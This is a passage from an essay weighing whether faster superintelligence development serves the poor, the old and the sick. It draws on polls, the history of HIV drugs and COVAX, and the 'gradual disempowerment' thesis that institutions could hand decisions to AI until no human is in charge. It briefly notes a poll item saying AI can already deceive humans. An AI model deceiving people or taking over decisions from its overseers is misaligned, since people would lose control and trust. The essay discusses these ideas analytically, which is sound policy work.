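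The disagreement affects the public's chances of having a say mainly when a procedure takes a year or two, as a careful national assembly followed by a vote would. The AI Act was too slow even at the old pace, and Taiwan's four-month process would be manageable even at METR's highest estimate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. If that extrapolation is correct, a national assembly that started today would report too late.

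How quickly a decision goes out of date also depends on what people decided. The computing threshold in Sanders and Casar's bill will cover too little if developers learn to achieve the same abilities with less computing. An assembly that decided how large a risk of extinction is acceptable would not have to meet again whenever a stronger model appeared.

A harder problem is that the public does not know which models exist. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could see one sudden jump and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration is clear only when Anthropic's internal models are included. Even specialists learn of it late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was published in November, too late to inform an assembly meeting in September. It agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July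 models posed little catastrophic risk, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Governments can act fast when they want to. In June 2026 the White House went from disclaiming any licensing of models to restricting two of them in ten days. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators in Moscow agreed on a ban on most nuclear tests in under two weeks, although their governments had been discussing one for years. But acting this fast leaves out the hearings, consultations and campaigns through which people without influence usually make themselves heard, and it shifts power to officials and executives who can decide alone.

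International bodies that include poor countries are among the slowest to act. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's tests, reports that the length of tasks AI models can complete now doubles about every three and a half months instead of every seven. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person. If that trend continues, models will be able to complete tasks about seven times as long after the ten months between the first and second meetings of the UN's Global Dialogue.

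Still, lack of time does not explain most of the exclusion so far. Anthropic had more than two years to use the principles it collected from the public before it published its new constitution. No developer has promised to follow the conclusions of a well-funded assembly, so nobody has tested whether deliberation can keep up. If such an assembly's conclusions were out of date by the time it delivered them, advocates of a slower pace would have stronger evidence. If it finished in four months and changed a release, that would support the view that deliberation can keep up.

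### When nobody needs your work

Governments and companies depend on people, which gives people influence beyond voting and shopping. A government needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so even a dictator has some reason to teach children to read and to keep adults healthy. A company needs staff, who might strike or leave. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence is much of the reason powerful institutions have stayed roughly in line with what people want, and that AI could end this dependence.

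The process they describe starts with ordinary competition. A firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI undercuts rivals that don't, so they have to follow or close. Wages then shrink as a share of the economy. In the United States, that share has stayed near 60% for over a century. Household spending makes up around 70% of national output there, so a large fall in the wage share would also reduce people's influence as customers. Young people then have less reason to train for jobs that machines may soon do, which makes the machines still more attractive to employers. Firms that have grown rich from AI can spend some of the money lobbying for rules that suit them.

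Governments would collect less tax from workers and more from AI companies. They could also automate the police and the army. Rulers have always had to consider that soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their relatives, but a ruler with obedient machines would not have to. Elections might continue, but whoever controlled the machines would risk less by losing or ignoring them.

Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with rentier states, which get their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. The girl in Azerbaijan already lives in such a state. Oil and gas make up around nine-tenths of her country's exports and roughly half of the state's revenue, and her parents have little influence over a government that hardly needs their taxes.

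Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine develop the same comparison in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays named after the "resource curse" that economists have blamed for misrule in oil-rich countries. They worry mainly about the people who would own or command AI. They argue that these people will have no financial reason to invest in anyone else once machines can supply all the labour they want. Kulveit and colleagues go further and consider a world in which even presidents and chief executives have handed over so many decisions to AI that no human is really in charge. The two futures might look much the same to a mother in Manila who has lost her call-centre job.

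Some economists doubt that people would become useless. Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, High-Paying Jobs in the Age of AI* (2024), argues from comparative advantage. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 legal documents or 20 school lessons, while a person can produce one of either in the same time. The machine is better at both, but each lesson it produces means five fewer documents, whereas a person who teaches a lesson gives up only one, so more gets produced overall if people teach. The argument holds only as long as computing is scarce. If the computing for a lesson eventually costs ten cents, no school will pay a teacher much more than that for it, and although comparative advantage guarantees her something to do, she will not be able to live on the pay.

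The evidence about oil is also mixed. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and did not find that growing dependence on oil and minerals made them less democratic. Other political scientists reply that the effect appears only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries and began to keep the money. Norway and Botswana were democracies before they became rich from oil and diamonds, and remained so. Those cases suggest that people who have secured their rights before a windfall are more likely to keep them.

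Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. Most do no paid work and none serve in the army, yet rich democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care. They vote in large numbers, their children care about them, and younger workers expect to be old one day. So people can keep a good deal of influence after the economy stops depending on their work, at least where elections are free. But this evidence is limited, because today's pensioners have the support of younger voters whose work and taxes the state still needs.

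Very poor people may have less leverage to lose than factory or office workers. A subsistence farmer in Chad has no leverage over a company in California, and little over her own government. The biggest losers would be people who sell their labour to richer countries, or who live in states that have recently come to depend on their taxes.

None of this shows that slower progress would help. Kulveit and colleagues chose the word "gradual" because they think people could lose their influence without any sudden leap in AI, and a slow loss may be harder to notice and resist. Speed matters mainly because it determines how long people have to use their leverage before they lose it. Suppose AI cut labour's share of national income from 60% to 20%. If this took 40 years, a country that votes every four years would hold ten elections in that time, and workers could still threaten to strike during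 the early ones. If it took eight years, there would be two elections. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers pay taxes and obey safety rules when they hire a person but have few similar obligations when they use AI. A legislature could correct that, but it would need time to do so.

Researchers could test the theory within a few years by watching governments whose revenue shifts from wages to AI profits. If those governments start to neglect schools and clinics, or to restrict protest, then Kulveit, Drago and their colleagues are right to be worried, and people with little power have a strong reason to want more time. If those governments keep spending as before, votes and habits evidently influence governments more than the theory implies.

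### HIV drugs, mobile phones and chatbots

In 1996 doctors showed that a combination of three drugs could keep people with HIV alive. In the United States the death rate from the disease fell by nearly half the following year. The drugs cost more than $10,000 per patient per year, and in sub-Saharan Africa, where most people with HIV lived, almost nobody could get them. At the end of 2003, the World Health Organization estimated that about 100,000 people there were receiving treatment, or 2% of those who needed it. Coverage didn't reach about half until the end of 2010. Zambians who fell ill with AIDS in 1996 rarely lived more than a year or two, so a seven-year delay meant that nearly all of them got no treatment.

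Price was only part of the reason. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered the combination for $350 a year, a fall of more than 96%, but most African patients and health ministries still couldn't afford it. Treatment spread quickly only after foreign donors began paying for it on a large scale around 2003. Governments made a difference too. Botswana used diamond revenue and help from donors to start free national treatment in 2002. In South Africa, President Thabo Mbeki questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government resisted the drugs. *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa* (Chigwedere et al., 2008) estimates that this resistance led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives between 2000 and 2005.

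Mobile phones reached poor people sooner and with much less help. According to World Bank data, sub-Saharan Africa had about two mobile subscriptions for every 100 people in 2000 and roughly 45 in 2010, close to the level in rich countries in 2000. Phone companies made money by selling airtime in tiny amounts to people who had never had a landline. Few donors were involved, and distribution didn't depend on clinics.

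AI chatbots have spread even faster. Microsoft (2026) estimates how many people have used a generative AI product by adjusting data from its own software for differences in devices, internet access and population. It divides the world into a richer Global North and a poorer Global South. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* gives the figures for the first quarter of 2026, and IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives those for the second.

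| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points | North's rate divided by South's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap between the Global North and South, measured in percentage points, has grown by more than a quarter, and news reports on these figures emphasise this. But the ratio between the two rates has barely changed, because use has risen by about a quarter in both groups. If use in the Global South keeps growing by 0.8 percentage points every three months, it will reach the North's early-2025 level in mid-2028. That is a lag of a little over three years, compared with about ten for the phone. The worldwide rate of 18.8% also implies that roughly two-thirds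 of all users already live in the Global South, because most people do.

The averages probably overstate AI use in the poorest countries. The Global South includes middle-income countries such as Brazil as well as Chad, and Microsoft has to adjust its data most where few people own a computer. In Anthropic's figures for 2025, countries with 1% higher income per head tend to use Claude 0.7% more per working-age person. On that pattern, a country with a tenth of another's income would have about a fifth of its use. Anthropic warns that AI could widen differences in living standards, as electricity and the combustion engine did, if its effects prove largest in rich countries.

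Falling prices will close some of this gap. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of running a model about as good as the one behind the first ChatGPT fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens (fragments of words) in two years. But cheaper models do not give people electricity, internet connections or basic digital skills. Microsoft attributes the divide to unequal access to all three, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

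People can also use a chatbot without gaining from it. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that weak data, management, institutions and infrastructure stop countries from turning access into jobs and better public services. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools for particular tasks that work in local languages. These tools do not require a more capable frontier model, so where small AI is what poor people need, they would lose little from a pause in frontier development.

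For the old and the sick, the most important prospect is a cure, and cures spread more like HIV drugs than like chatbots, because patients need clinics and nurses to get them. AI may also speed up the invention of medicines less than it speeds up programming. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory. A cure for ageing might be an exception, if superintelligence could design one that was cheap and simple to make. Otherwise, the seven years that Zambians waited are a better guide to the delay than the three-year lag in chatbots.

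### Whether waiting would bring the benefits closer

The history of HIV treatment is often cited, rightly, as a warning against leaving distribution to the market, but it does not show that slower invention would have helped. If regulators had held the drugs back in 1996 until African clinics could supply them, tens of thousands more Americans would have died, and Africans would probably have waited at least as long. Cipla could copy the drugs cheaply because other companies had already developed them. Activists were able to demand treatment for Africans by pointing to Americans the drugs had kept alive.

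The same reasoning applies to advanced AI if we set aside the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a treatment takes eight years to get from a laboratory in Boston to a village in Malawi. If developers wait three years before building the system that invents it, the treatment arrives in eleven years. It can still arrive in eight, but only if people use the three years to build clinics, train staff and arrange the money, and so cut delivery to five years. The villagers get it sooner only if each year of waiting cuts delivery by more than a year. If nobody prepares during the pause, everyone waits longer, and the villagers with the least time left are the most likely to die before the treatment comes.

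Late benefits are therefore a reason to plan distribution early, but only a weak reason to slow down. The case for delay has to rest on safety, the public's right to decide, or the loss of bargaining power. But Bostrom cannot claim that the poor would benefit from haste without saying who will pay for the clinics. If a poor woman has two years to live and the treatment takes seven years to reach her, she will almost certainly gain nothing, and she would bear the risk of an early launch mostly for the sake of richer patients.

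A developer or government could strengthen the case for rapid progress by getting a treatment designed with AI to poor countries within a year or two of rich ones. If the first such drugs take as long to reach poor countries as HIV drugs did, a dying patient in Zambia will have much less reason to want superintelligence early than a patient in Boston with the same illness and the same few months to live.

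## What do people with little power or little time say they want?

Polls give little support to the prudential argument's prediction that the old, the sick and the poor will want superintelligence sooner than other people do. Hardly anyone tells pollsters that AI is moving too slowly, and Americans over 65 are at least as likely as young ones to think it is moving too fast. It is less clear what they mean by "too fast", or whether they would say the same about progress toward a cure.

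### Older Americans on the pace of AI

In May 2026, YouGov found that 79% of Americans aged 65 and over thought AI was developing too fast, the highest share of any age group, compared with 64% of adults under 30. Three months earlier, Pew had found almost no difference by age, with between 61% and 65% of each age group thinking AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*).

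Much of the disagreement probably comes from the answer options. Pew Research Center (2026) offered "not sure", and 16% chose it. The answers YouGov published for its May poll add up to 100% without that option. When YouGov (2026) asked a similar question about three weeks later, 12% picked none of the three speeds, and 65% said "too quickly", compared with 71% in May. The most recent figures come from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults held that view in late September.

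| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | No view | Too fast, among those with a view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% | 75% |
| YouGov, 9–11 May | 71% | 27% | 2% | 0% | 71% |
| YouGov, 29 May–1 June | 65% | 22% | 1% | 12% | 74% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | about 25% | 8% | about 3% | 66% |

The "not sure" option may also explain why age mattered in YouGov's poll but not in Pew's. In Pew's survey, 21% of people aged 65 and over were unsure how AI would affect society, against 8% of those under 30. If the same shares were unsure about the pace and YouGov had let them say so, its figure would have dropped from 79% to 62% for the oldest group and from 64% to 59% for the youngest, which is close to the flat pattern Pew found.

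The samples also differ. The Economist/YouGov poll (2026) interviewed 1,549 adult citizens in early May, drawn from people who had signed up to take surveys. Perhaps 350 of them were 65 or over, so the margin of error for that group is around six points. Pew recruits its panel by writing to random addresses, and 1,290 of its 5,119 respondents were 65 or over, so its margin for that group is three points. Pew's survey is therefore the better guide to how much age matters, which it suggests is very little.

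Few older Americans are asking for AI to move faster. People aged 65 and over make up somewhat less than a quarter of American adults, so even if all of the 2% who told Pew that AI was too slow were in that age group, they would be only about a tenth of it. AP-NORC's figure of 8% would allow a larger share, but Labow breaks those results down by party (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too quickly") and not by age.

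AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* reports that 91% of Baby Boomers and 63% of Millennials said in a 2025 Axios Harris poll that companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". This result is even more lopsided, but it deserves less weight. Few people would want a company to get it wrong, so we can't tell how many respondents cared about slowness.

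Younger people have also become more worried. Pew has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who are more concerned than excited rose from 31% to 55% in five years. Among people 65 and over, it rose from 43% to 59%, and only 4% are now more excited than concerned.

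### Asking about superintelligence itself

A retired teacher who thinks AI is moving too fast may be thinking of fake videos, or of her grandson using AI for his homework. When Pew asked people what type of AI they thought of first, 29% named chatbots and 1% named something medical. Someone could consistently want fewer chatbots and a faster search for cancer drugs.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published a survey that came closer to Bostrom's question. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) described "superhuman AI" to 2,000 American adults and asked them to judge reasons for and against building it. Of those surveyed, 58% thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build it, and 66% thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to.

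The pollsters then asked how developers should proceed with superhuman AI. They classed 64% of adults as "not bought in", meaning that they wanted it built only after developers had confirmed that it was safe and controllable, or never (30% chose never). People aged 55 and over made up 45% of this group but are about 38% of American adults, which implies that roughly three-quarters of older people were not bought in, compared with 57% of younger people. This is the best evidence here that older Americans want caution about superintelligence in particular. However, it comes from a campaign's own poll, and most of the "not bought in" group would accept the technology if it were shown to be safe.

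That condition may suit their interests better than the simplest version of the prudential argument implies. An American of 65 has about a 1.5% chance of dying within a year. If safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10% a year, as in the earlier examples, Bostrom's equation implies that she should wait whenever the risk is above about 12%. At 80, when the yearly chance of death is about 5%, the limit is 32%. Dario Amodei's estimate of the risk, 10 to 25%, falls mostly between those limits. A 65-year-old who accepts his estimate and wants a delay may be right that it serves her interest, but an 80-year-old would be wrong if longer life is all that counts. Pollsters who publish a single figure for everyone over 65 don't show the views of the oldest people separately, although the prediction depends most on them.

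### Poorer Americans

Poorer Americans do not seem to expect the gains that would give them a prudential reason to favour faster AI development. In Pew's survey, 17% of lower-income adults thought AI would affect them positively over the next 20 years, and 32% thought it would affect them negatively. Among upper-income adults, 34% expected a positive effect and 24% a negative one. Lower-income adults were also more than twice as likely to be unsure (27% against 11%).

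YouGov found that 56% of people with family incomes under $50,000 were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they or their families rely on, compared with 47% of people with higher incomes. A much larger survey seems to point the other way. In the Anthropic Public Record, which Anthropic paid for and which covered 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over (Anthropic, 2026), worry about job loss rose with education. It was nearly ten percentage points higher among people with postgraduate degrees than among those whose education ended at high school.

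The two results are compatible because the questions differ. The Public Record lists job loss among 20 possible harms from AI, and a lawyer can worry about it in general while feeling fairly safe herself. YouGov asked about jobs the family depends on. A cleaner whose household has no savings has more to fear from losing her job than the lawyer does, even if a machine is less likely to take it.

Poorer households also favour stronger measures. Bryson Gillette asked for views on several approaches to advanced AI. Among households with incomes under $50,000, the most popular was heavily regulated development, which was popular with every income group. The second most popular was an immediate pause until developers prove safety, which did not reach the top three among richer households.

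These answers fit a belief that the gains from AI will go to other people. Nearly two-thirds of Americans told YouGov that AI was unlikely to create economic gains that benefit everyone. In Jones's model, poorer people should accept more risk than rich people because their consumption would grow just as quickly as rich people's. But people who expect no growth in their own income have no such reason to accept risk.

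However, none of these respondents is poor by world standards. Pew's lower-income group includes a family of three with $50,000 a year, or about $46 a day per person, so the group's answers can't represent those of someone living on $3 a day.

### Poorer countries

The most striking evidence from poorer countries comes from interviews with an AI company's own users. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Claude also sorted their answers into categories and rated how positive each person felt about AI.

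People in poorer regions were more hopeful. Claude rated 24% of interviewees in sub-Saharan Africa as negative about AI, compared with 35% in North America and 36% in Western Europe. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18% expressed no concern, compared with 8% in North America. Many African and South Asian interviewees saw AI as a way to start a business without capital or to learn without good schools. An entrepreneur in Nigeria who described living hand to mouth hoped AI could help break that cycle, but added that "it still depends on me".

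Interviewing a product's users leaves out people who tried it and gave up, people who dislike it, and people who have never heard of it. Polls of the general public in the United States give an idea of how much this matters. In every country Anthropic reports on, at least 60% of interviewees were positive about AI overall, while Pew found that 23% of American adults expected AI to be good for them personally. The questions differ, but the gap between American users and Americans in general is more than three times as large as the gap between interviewees in North America and Africa. A small difference between regions in who signs up could therefore produce the whole regional pattern.

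Such a difference is likely. About 2,000 interviewees came from sub-Saharan Africa, or one for every 600,000 people there, compared with one for every 17,000 in North America. Where few people use a product, those who do are probably more unusual. Anthropic acknowledges that its users are probably early adopters, and that AI may seem less threatening in places where it has not yet changed many jobs. The AI interviewer also asked about hopes before fears, and customers may be politer about AI when an AI is asking.

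Representative surveys support a weaker version of the claim. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in June 2025, and that concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed that year. But concern does not simply rise with a country's income. About half of Brazilians were mainly concerned, as in the US, while only 16% of people in South Korea, a rich country, were.

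Some of these opinions may be based on little knowledge of AI. In Pew's survey, only 12% of Kenyans and 14% of Indians had heard a lot about it. Ipsos, which polls online in about 30 countries, finds more enthusiasm for AI in places such as Indonesia than in the United States, but warns that its samples in poorer countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. The girl in Azerbaijan would not be in any of these surveys, because pollsters rarely interview children.

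People can also be hopeful about AI without wanting it developed quickly. A Kenyan farmer might be delighted with a chatbot that identifies crop diseases and still object to a 10% risk of human extinction. A pollster could only find out by explaining the risk to her and asking whether she would accept it.

### People who are seriously ill

Dying people have the strongest reason to want AI to advance quickly, but these polls provide almost no information about their views. Pew and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania publish results by age, but not by health. Pew's survey also excludes people who live in institutions such as nursing homes. Pew did ask about work, and 6% of respondents, roughly 300 people, said a disability kept them from working. Pew could publish this group's views on the pace of AI with a margin of error of about seven points. Many of them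 will not be dying, but their views would be a better guide to what sick people think than the views of healthy pensioners are.

Some of Anthropic's interviewees came close to making Bostrom's case. A software engineer in Poland hoped that "AI acceleration" would help find a cure for a daughter's neural disorder, and said this mattered most. About 9% of interviewees mainly wanted AI to solve large problems for society. Many of them talked about health care, often because they had lost relatives or were chronically ill themselves. Because the interviewees were volunteers, the survey can't show how common such views are.

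Tsevat and colleagues' study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 and over offers firmer evidence, but about a different choice, whether to trade length of life for better health. On average, the patients considered a year in their current health equal to 9.7 months in excellent health, and about four in ten would not give up any time.

These patients valued their remaining time highly, so they might eagerly accept a chance of centuries more, which would support Bostrom's argument. But they also refused to give up much of that time for better health. If we treat losing one month out of twelve as equivalent to a one-in-twelve chance of immediate death, most of them would have accepted a risk of no more than about 8% to be healthy for their last year. The researchers didn't offer them extra years, so we don't know how much risk they would have taken for a longer life. A hospital could repeat the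 study with that question at little cost, which would test the prudential argument on the people it is supposed to help.

### Why wishes and interests might come apart

If a fast launch would be best for many old and sick people and they oppose it anyway, there is some evidence that disbelief in the cures is not the reason. In Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 63% of Americans aged 65 and over expect AI to have a positive effect on medical research over the next ten years, compared with 43% of those under 30. Yet 70% of the older group also think the government has done too little to regulate AI. In the Public Record, 48% of people put curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's among their top three hopes for AI, making it the most popular hope.

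However, someone can believe that AI will help researchers without believing that it will reverse ageing. An 80-year-old who expects better cancer drugs in 2040 will not expect to live to take them. She may hope that they help her children but see no benefit for herself, and she may find the centuries of extra life in Bostrom's calculation far-fetched. She is not irrational to ignore a benefit if she has seen no good evidence that it will come.

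Older people may also be thinking of others. In Annenberg's surveys, half of people over 65 expected AI to be bad for employment, though only 8% worried about losing their own job or hours, since most had retired. This is only weak evidence of concern for others, because a person can predict unemployment without caring much about it.

Concern for generations not yet born seems to play a smaller part, at least until somebody raises it. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) asked members of the British and American public to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Participants thought extinction was very bad and that society should prevent it. But when asked which step was worse, from no catastrophe to 80% dead or from 80% dead to everyone dead, only about a quarter of the Americans chose the second. Most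 focused on the people who would die rather than on the future that would be lost.

Their answers depended on how the scenario was described. When the catastrophe was described as sterilising people instead of killing them, nearly half thought the step to extinction was the worse one. When they were told that humanity would otherwise have a very long and extremely good future, about three-quarters thought so. Supporters of superintelligence predict such a future. If they convinced the public of it, people might become more anxious to avoid extinction and so more willing to wait.

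Distrust of the people in charge probably explains more. In the Public Record, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. When CBS News (2026) asked about the companies' aims, 71% of adults thought they were trying to make scientific and medical advances and 78% thought they were trying to gain more power for themselves, so at least 49% believed both. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found that 67% of Americans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

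Someone with these beliefs can want the cure and still want a delay. If she thinks the people running a launch are careless, she should also think it more likely to fail, and in Bostrom's formula a higher risk is a reason to wait. For many people, "too fast" may be mostly a complaint that nobody trustworthy is in control. The Public Record supports this reading. When respondents were asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices and 44% chose putting safety before growth, but only 27% chose slowing development for safety.

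The remaining explanation is that people are mistaken, and they could be mistaken in either direction. They may overlook the deaths that happen every year without AI, or treat the present as safe because it is familiar. They do not seem to wildly exaggerate the danger of superintelligence. YouGov found that 22% agreed that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds it, while 50% disagreed.

Knowing more about AI would not obviously make people favour faster development. Bryson Gillette tested what people knew about AI's present abilities. Among those with high scores, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those with low scores. But some of the correct answers were alarming, such as that AI can already deceive humans, so the test partly measured whether people had heard bad news about AI. The pollsters also found that 52% of people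 who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development. These people know more about AI than most, but their incomes also depend on it.

### Overriding what people say

Paternalism means interfering with someone's choice, against her will, for her own good. A developer would be acting paternalistically if he launched superintelligence early over the objections of old people and told them it was in their interest. If he launched it for profit, he would be ignoring them. If he launched it to save patients who had begged him to hurry, he would be imposing a risk on some people for the sake of others. That might be right or wrong, but he could not justify it by the objectors' interests.

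The same test applies to delay. A regulator who stops a launch because it could kill a dying man's neighbours is not being paternalistic towards him, even though he may lose his only chance of a cure.

Correcting someone's mistake need not mean overriding them. John Stuart Mill gave the example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. Mill thought that if the man knew about the danger, the choice was usually his. AI developers have time to inform people. If an old woman opposes faster development only because she has never heard that it might help to cure her illness, they can tell her and ask again, as organisers of citizens' assemblies already do with other questions. If she still says no, they have learned what she wants, and going ahead for her benefit would be paternalism.

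If people distrust AI companies, the companies could submit to outside inspectors with real power, or accept liability for the harm they cause, and then see whether people changed their minds. More information about cures would not resolve that distrust. Companies that refused these measures would have little basis for complaining that the public was acting against its own interests.

Even if 79% of people aged 65 and over think AI is moving too fast, they cannot give up a dying patient's claim for him. A patient in that age group may be among those who don't think so, and the pollsters grouped people by age without asking how long they had to live.

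## Have earlier promises to share been kept?

Most Americans doubt that AI's economic gains will benefit everyone, but leading AI companies have promised that they will. Dennis and colleagues point out that "broadly distributed benefits" is the first principle in OpenAI's charter, and that Google DeepMind's mission is to make sure AI benefits everyone. But most of those benefits do not exist yet, so companies can promise to share them without giving up much yet. Governments, companies and international bodies have made similar promises about vaccines, minerals and oil, some long enough ago that we can see whether they were kept.

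### Vaccines for poor countries

In 2020, before regulators had approved any COVID-19 vaccine, a group of health organisations set up COVAX to buy doses for the whole world. Donors would pay for countries that could not afford doses. Gavi, the vaccine alliance that helped run the scheme, said COVAX aimed to deliver up to two billion doses by the end of 2021. About 950 million would go free to lower-income countries, and up to another 950 million to countries that paid for their own. The remaining 100 million were for people such as refugees, in case no government vaccinated them.

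COVAX had delivered roughly 910 million doses by 30 December 2021 (Press Herald, 2022), less than half the target. The poorest countries received a larger share of what they were promised. Inquirer's *Covax delivers one billionth COVID-19 vaccine dose* quotes the head of Gavi as saying that nearly 90% of the first billion doses were free doses for low- and lower-middle-income countries. At that rate, about 800 million free doses had arrived by the end of the year, some 85% of the number promised. Most of the shortfall was in doses for countries that were supposed to pay, many of which had bought vaccines directly from manufacturers.

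However, about a third of the year's doses arrived in December, too late to protect, for example, an old man in Malawi who caught the virus in July. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose, compared with about three-quarters in rich countries.

Nobody could force the doses to come sooner. COVAX had a contract with the Serum Institute of India, its main supplier, but in spring 2021 the Indian government stopped vaccine exports while the disease was killing thousands of Indians a day. Health Policy Watch reports that COVAX then cut its target for the year to 930 million doses, which it almost met. Rich countries also outbid COVAX and hoarded doses. Their leaders answered to voters who wanted vaccines for their own parents, and Ghanaians had no vote in those elections.

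COVAX missed its target but still did a great deal of good. By the end of 2022, it had delivered 1.9 billion doses to countries with donor-funded vaccines and helped to avert 2.7 million deaths, according to Gavi figures reported by Health Policy Watch. Its first doses reached Ghana less than three months after Britain began vaccinating, and within about two years more than half the people in the donor-funded countries had received a full course. HIV drugs, by contrast, took about 14 years to reach roughly half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed them. Raising money and placing orders before the vaccines existed probably shortened the wait considerably.

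### Virus samples in exchange for doses

Governments have since tried to write a stronger promise. In May 2025 they adopted the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Organization (WHO) describes as legally binding. A country that found a dangerous new virus would share samples and the virus's genetic sequence, and manufacturers that joined the system would share the resulting products. During a pandemic, each manufacturer would aim to make 20% of its output available to WHO as it was produced, at least half of that as a donation.

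Manufacturers made about 11 billion COVID-19 vaccine doses in 2021. A one-fifth share would have been 2.2 billion doses, slightly more than COVAX's original target, and at least 1.1 billion of them would have been free. Because the share applies to each month's production, poor countries would also have received doses from the start instead of waiting for rich countries to finish.

The Pandemic Agreement's sharing terms are not in force, because governments left the details to an annex and cannot join the agreement until they have finished it. They missed their first deadline, in May 2026. In June, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) appealed to heads of government to help complete the annex. After another round of talks in November, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new goal.

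The remaining disagreements are basic. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that in September delegates were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential and which laboratories and databases should take part. They reached no consensus, though some saw positions converging and thought the stakes too high to rush. The same month, one of the agreement's architects warned against losing momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026). If a pandemic began this winter, poor countries would again depend on donors and on whatever they could buy.

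Poor countries have something to bargain with in these talks because vaccine makers need samples. In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu viruses to the World Health Organization after learning that a foreign company was making a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. In 2011, governments agreed on a system for influenza in which manufacturers sign contracts to set aside part of any future pandemic vaccine. The contracts commit manufacturers before anyone knows which country will need the doses most, but there hasn't been an influenza pandemic since then, so the contracts are untested.

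### "The common heritage of mankind"

Potato-sized lumps containing nickel, cobalt and manganese cover parts of the deep ocean floor. In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed that these metals belong to all of humanity, before the few countries able to reach them could divide them up. Three years later the General Assembly declared the seabed beyond national borders "the common heritage of mankind", and no country voted against it.

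The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea turned the phrase "common heritage of mankind" into detailed rules for mining the international seabed. A rich country's company that wanted to mine there would have to propose two sites of similar value. A new body, the International Seabed Authority, would let the company mine one and reserve the other for developing countries or for the Authority's own mining business, the Enterprise. Rich countries would help finance the Enterprise, and companies would have to sell it their technology on fair terms. The Authority would also collect payments from miners and distribute them, giving particular attention to the needs of poor countries.

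The United States, Britain and West Germany refused to sign. By 1993 enough countries had ratified the convention to bring it into force, but almost all of them were developing countries with no means of mining the seabed. They accepted a new agreement in 1994 to get the industrial countries to join. It removed the duties to finance the Enterprise and to sell it technology, and it let small groups of industrial countries block the Authority's decisions. The United States still did not ratify the convention.

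By April 2025 no company had mined the international seabed commercially, so the International Seabed Authority had no mining revenue to distribute. That month President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under a 1980 American law, outside the Authority's control. Five days later a Canadian firm, The Metals Company, applied for an American permit. It already held exploration rights in areas reserved for developing countries, through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga had sponsored. The Authority's rules allow this, so even the reserved sites may mainly enrich foreign shareholders.

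Metal prices and the difficulty of the work had kept mining unprofitable, so the lack of money did not in itself break the promise. But poor countries lost much of what they had been promised before there was anything to share, because the countries with the technology needed only to stay out until the others offered them better terms.

### Alaska's oil dividend

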